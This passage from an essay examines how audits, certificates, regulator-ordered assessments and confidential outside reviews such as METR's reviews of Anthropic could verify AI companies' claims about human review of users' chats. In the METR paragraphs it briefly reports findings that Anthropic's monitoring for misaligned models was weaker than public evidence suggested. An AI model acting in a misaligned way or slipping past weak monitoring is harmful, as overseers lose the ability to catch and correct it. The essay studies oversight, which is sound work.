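Hospitals have used access logs in this way for years. In 2008 the UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles moved to dismiss at least 13 employees for looking at Britney Spears's medical records without a good reason. In Finland, a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her records, but the system showed only the five most recent consultations, and by department, not by person, so she couldn't prove her claim and lost in the Finnish courts. The European Court of Human Rights held the same year that Finland had failed to protect her private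 life.

An AI company would presumably pay for an audit of its log, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. This incentive has already caused problems in other privacy assessments.

### Certificates and ordered assessments

Companies often point customers to a security certificate or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The more demanding type of SOC 2 report tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The company pays the firm and decides which controls to describe. The report must cover security, but the company can choose whether it also covers privacy.

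A SOC 2 report might show that only authorised people could open users' chats. But a company could authorise several hundred contractors, tell users about none of them, and still pass. The full report usually goes to business customers who agree to keep it confidential, so an individual user would see only a badge on a website.

Facebook's record shows that assessments ordered by a regulator can fail. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required it to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an academic had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting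 firm. It later estimated that the data could have come from as many as 87 million people.

The lawyer Megan Gray, then a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) why such a result was possible. The FTC had ordered "assessments", which are looser than audits. An assessor could rely heavily on the managers' assertions and measure the company against goals it had largely set for itself. The public saw only redacted versions of the assessments.

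The FTC changed its approach when it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. The new order required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, instead of relying mainly on management's statements. It also let the FTC approve and remove the assessor. An assessor who has to take samples should be much less likely to miss something like the 12 failures in the invented audit.

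The FTC can order these assessments only after it has brought a case, so most AI companies face no such check on their human review. The assessments don't normally become public, so Ring's customers can't easily find out whether its assessors have looked at who opens their videos.

### Reviewers with confidential access

In another approach, developed in AI safety, a company shows an outside group confidential material and the group publishes its own judgment. The best examples are the reviews of Anthropic's catastrophic risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. None of these reviews concerned users' privacy, but they show which terms make confidential review informative.

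For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought Anthropic's report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. An outside reader can therefore publicly dispute a company's document even while working with the company.

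In October, METR published its view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

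That last finding is the most relevant to human review. The outsiders thought less of the company's safeguards after seeing the withheld material, and the public found out. Someone who compared OpenAI's instructions to its graders with its help pages could likewise tell the public whether the instructions made the company's public account look better or worse.

The October review also had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. In a privacy review on these terms, outsiders would read a longer, confidential account of the company's practices but have no logs to check it against.

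Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could no longer veto METR's conclusions. It could still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

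The first results under broader access show that this exception matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

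Redaction didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A company would have a weaker case for redacting facts about human review. A rival couldn't build a better model by learning how many chats contractors read or how often the log lacked a valid reason for reading one. The instructions to graders are more valuable, but an outside reviewer could describe them without publishing them.

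SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

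The point about authority is hard to dispute, because if METR found a serious problem, it could publish its opinion but couldn't make Anthropic change anything. That matters less for claims about human review, where the public first needs to know reliably whether a statement is true. The social ties matter more, because users would be relying entirely on the reviewer's honesty about evidence they can't see. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A data protection regulator or a consumer group has fewer ties to AI companies, but it would probably need technical help.

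Confidential access could also reduce users' privacy. An outsider with an employee's access might be able to open users' chats, so the company would have to limit and log that access and mention it in its disclosure.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising to hire outside auditors: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each must hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which all had people listening to users' recordings in 2019, are not among the six.

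These auditors will probably not examine what the companies tell users about human review. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the controls that the auditors are supposed to assess concern what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and the dangers of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The list does not include users' privacy or the accuracy of companies' statements to users.

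The auditors may still come across human review. The accord covers models in use as well as in training, and a company that wants to stop someone from getting help with a chemical weapon may well have people read flagged chats. An auditor testing that safeguard might ask for some of the figures that outsiders lack, such as how many flags the reviewers receive, how quickly they read them and how often they are wrong. But the auditor would be checking whether the reviewers catch dangerous people, and could find no fault with the company even if its users had never heard of the reviewers.

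The public might not see the auditors' findings, because under the accord the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Although the accord doesn't require it, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta could ask them to sample the access logs and compare the results with the companies' help pages, and then publish what they find.
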